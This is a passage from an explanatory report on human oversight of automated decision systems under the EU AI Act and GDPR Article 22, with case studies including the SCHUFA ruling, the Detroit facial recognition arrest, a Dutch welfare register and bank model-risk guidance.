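An organisation can also sort cases by what makes them difficult. In the system that Bachar and colleagues built, the AI can mark a case as unclear because evidence is missing or because the rules do not cover it. They propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using the others to improve the rules. In an insurer, the claims department could handle missing evidence, since its staff can telephone the repair shop. A central team could handle gaps in the rules, because these affect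 every department and one new rule can settle hundreds of later claims without review.

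## Laws that require human oversight

An organisation can decide whether human review is worthwhile only where the law does not require it. For decisions such as those on hiring, lending and welfare, European law gives people a right to human involvement or will soon require organisations to provide it, even if a reviewer would add more errors than they remove.

### What the AI Act asks of developers and users

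The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets detailed oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety parts of regulated products. Others are stand-alone systems used in areas including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the courts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Retail discounting is not one of the areas covered, so a retailer can still choose how much oversight its prices get.

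Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system well enough to notice faults, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. With the same qualification, they must be able to override the system "in any particular situation" and stop it with a button or something similar.

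The vending-machine company's cap of two changes per machine and Zalando's filter worked well, but similar limits would be hard to reconcile with this power to override if the software ranked job applicants. Article 14 gives the power to the people assigned to oversight, not to every user, so an employer could perhaps cap most recruiters' changes and let a few overseers override without limit. No court has tested this reading, because the duty does not yet apply.

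When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would reject 60 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would stop 84 per cent. But if each also wrongly rejected 3 per cent of true matches, together they would lose about 6 per cent. EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check for police, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

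According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system, called deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, tell workers before using it in the workplace, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

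The article doesn't specify how much time counts as support or what share of errors an overseer should catch. An insurer could name a trained reviewer with full authority but allow only 30 seconds per case, which in the earlier example meant catching 15 per cent of errors. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe this as nominal oversight, in which reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common the problem is. A company could show that its oversight works by planting known errors and recording how many its reviewers find, but neither article requires this.

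### When the duties begin

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending regulation, shows that the EU did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. However, the EU allowed the Commission to limit Article 14 for regulated products whose own safety law already gives equal or better protection.

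A stand-alone system already on the EU market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. This gives an employer with an old hiring tool a reason not to improve it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

Every organisation that uses AI, whatever the risk, must already support the development of its staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Before July 2026, the Act required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI.

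### When a score counts as the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as an automatic loan refusal. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

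According to Baum and Laux, Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human was present in the chain of decisions, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether the oversight is effective. Routinely approving every case therefore does not satisfy Article 14.

When one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it, it can be unclear whether a person is involved in the decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

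According to the *OQ v Land Hessen* judgment (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the German court that referred the case worried that if only the lender made an automated decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information. The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The lawyer Ruth Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

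The same reasoning could apply to a company that ranks job applicants for employers, if the employers nearly always reject those ranked lowest. Whether it applies is less clear if employers overrule one low ranking in ten.

Data protection authorities have tried to answer that question by looking at how often people disagree with the software. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Such guidance could make decisions worse. In the insurer's threshold example, the most accurate reviewer overturned 1.9 per cent of claims and left 316 errors. If that reviewer overturned 5.3 per cent for fear of the regulator, 448 errors would remain.

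Article 22 also gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that people can lose the GDPR's protections on automated decisions once a human takes part, and may then learn little about how the decision was made. The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 this way. The AI Act will narrow the gap further by requiring deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems to inform people even when the software only assists with a decision about them.

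The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider revision of the GDPR. Governments appeared to have dropped that change from a draft compromise reviewed in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The law firm NautaDutilh reported in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the EU had not yet agreed on the revision and that the existing rules remained fully in force.

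### Green's case against oversight policies

Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests they cannot do so reliably.

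Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most controversial uses of algorithms, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare. Discretion helps little if people usually override the algorithm in the wrong cases. None of the documents defines meaningful involvement, and the steps they suggest often fail. Automation bias, for example, persists even after training and instructions to check the system, which is a problem for a law that asks overseers to "remain aware" of it.

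Green also objects that a promise of oversight makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts blame to the person who operates it. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The system's three suppliers blamed the operators. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At that error rate, reviewers who rejected 60 per cent of false matches and 3 per cent of true ones would still pass on about 38 false matches for every 4 true ones. Review would be far better than none, but the decision to buy the system would still cause most of the harm.

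In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never does is pointless.

Green's conclusion about people's ability to oversee algorithms is probably too general. Staff at the child-maltreatment hotline corrected many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and some of the business experiments found that people improved on the software when they had information it lacked. The conclusion fits best where officials have little information beyond what the algorithm uses, as the bail judges did, and this is true of many of the public decisions for which lawmakers most want oversight.

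In place of these policies, Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval. This moves the main decision from the person overseeing the algorithm to the institution. The procedure would take time, and Green did not test whether agencies that follow it choose better systems.

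### Accountability and appeal

Human involvement can be valuable even if it does not reduce errors overall. Someone refused a benefit may want a person to hear their side and answer for the result, which software cannot do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes part of this idea in a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's actions be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The Detroit detective could have checked the match better but had no say in choosing the system, so by this standard responsibility for the system belonged with the people who chose it.

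An appeal is also likely to be more accurate than routine review, because the person affected can supply private information, such as a document missing from the file, and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose the insurer's software refuses 2,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. If 30 per cent of the customers with a wrong refusal appeal, and 5 per cent of the rest, the insurer receives 150 appeals, 60 of them justified. The reviewer with the 60 per cent hit rate and 3 per cent false-alarm rate would correct 36 refusals and wrongly reverse about 3. The same reviewer did more harm than good when checking every claim, because only 4 per cent of those decisions were wrong, compared with 40 per cent of the appealed ones.

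Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain. In the example, 140 of the 200 customers never appeal. A right to appeal therefore works best alongside another check, such as an expert's review of a random sample of refusals.

### A welfare tool in a Dutch register

Some Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use so that the public can scrutinise them. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one city's register, which listed 18 systems in use. They focused on Avola, software that applies the written rules on who qualifies for welfare benefits. According to the register, Avola only supports the decision and a caseworker has the final say.

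The researchers worked with eight people: four city staff, two from a municipal ombudsman's office, which handles citizens' complaints, and two from civil society groups. One of the civil society participants pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as whether they are short of time or must justify to quality assurance staff any departure from Avola's recommendation. If only disagreement requires a written reason, agreeing is easier. The same requirement can reduce needless changes, as in forecasting, so its effect depends on how often the software is wrong.

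Nobody at the city seemed to know how often that was. The register recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights, but did not publish the assessment. In the copy the researchers obtained, the answer to a question about error measures was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Complaints went back to the caseworker responsible for the case, and the researchers suspected that nobody analysed them together. If so, a mistake in the coded rules could affect hundreds of people while each complaint looked like a separate incident.

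De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights, and its supplier may have tested it more thoroughly than the assessment shows. They did not interview caseworkers or benefit claimants or measure errors. Their study shows that a city can name a human decision-maker and complete an impact assessment without publishing, or apparently having, the figures needed to judge whether the oversight works.

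### Bank supervisors' rules on models

Banks have an older form of oversight that focuses on the model rather than on individual decisions. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They expected banks to keep a firm-wide inventory of their models and to have each one checked by people who had not developed it, did not use it and had no stake in the result. Supervisors can replace such guidance without a new law, so what banks must do today may differ from the 2011 text.

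The supervisors called the aim "effective challenge" and said that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Article 26 of the AI Act requires competence and authority, which cover the last two, but it does not mention incentives. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of loans approved could meet the article's conditions and still have a reason to approve every loan.

Checking the model can reveal errors that no reviewer of single cases would see. If a credit model underestimates the income of self-employed applicants by 10 per cent, each refusal may look reasonable to a loan officer, but a validator who compares 5,000 predictions with repayments can find the pattern. The validator will not notice, however, that one applicant's file contains somebody else's debts. Under the AI Act, a bank that complies with EU financial law on internal governance automatically meets the duty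 to monitor a high-risk system, though it must still appoint competent overseers.

### What goes to the centre and what stays in departments

The law's duties fall on the organisation, so the whole organisation can be liable for one department's mistake. In the model of delegation, this raises *H*, the harm that a department's choice does to others, and makes central control more attractive. Somebody must also know which systems the organisation uses before it can work out which are high-risk, keep their logs or warn the supplier about a fault. A public authority must check that a high-risk system is in the EU's database before using it. A central inventory is the obvious way to do this, and the Dutch researchers cite evidence that registers prompt public bodies to take stock of their algorithms and risks.

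An inventory of tools is not enough, because the same tool can be high-risk in one department and not in another. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. It recommends an approved written note on why each system is or is not high-risk, and warns that an organisation chart does not prove that anyone oversees a system. If a recruiter secretly pastes applications into an approved chatbot and asks for a ranking, the central office has the tool on its list but no record of that use. The office therefore depends on departments to report how they use their tools.

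Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures. A central office can set the training and minimum time per case, but the claims department knows which of its people understand repair costs and which cases deserve a second look. If the central office appoints its own staff as overseers, they are more independent but know less about the department's work, as with a central review pool. It could instead appoint people within the department and let them suspend the system without their manager's permission, which would give them the authority the Act requires.

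Departments also keep their freedom over most everyday uses, such as stock control, price setting and drafting routine letters. These generally fall outside the high-risk rules, so a company can still forbid overrides, cap them or leave the decision to the software. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, notes that public-sector algorithms often redistribute discretion among frontline staff, technical systems and managers instead of removing it. Centralising legal compliance may also redistribute discretion within a company, because whoever decides that a use is not high-risk also decides that nobody has to oversee it.
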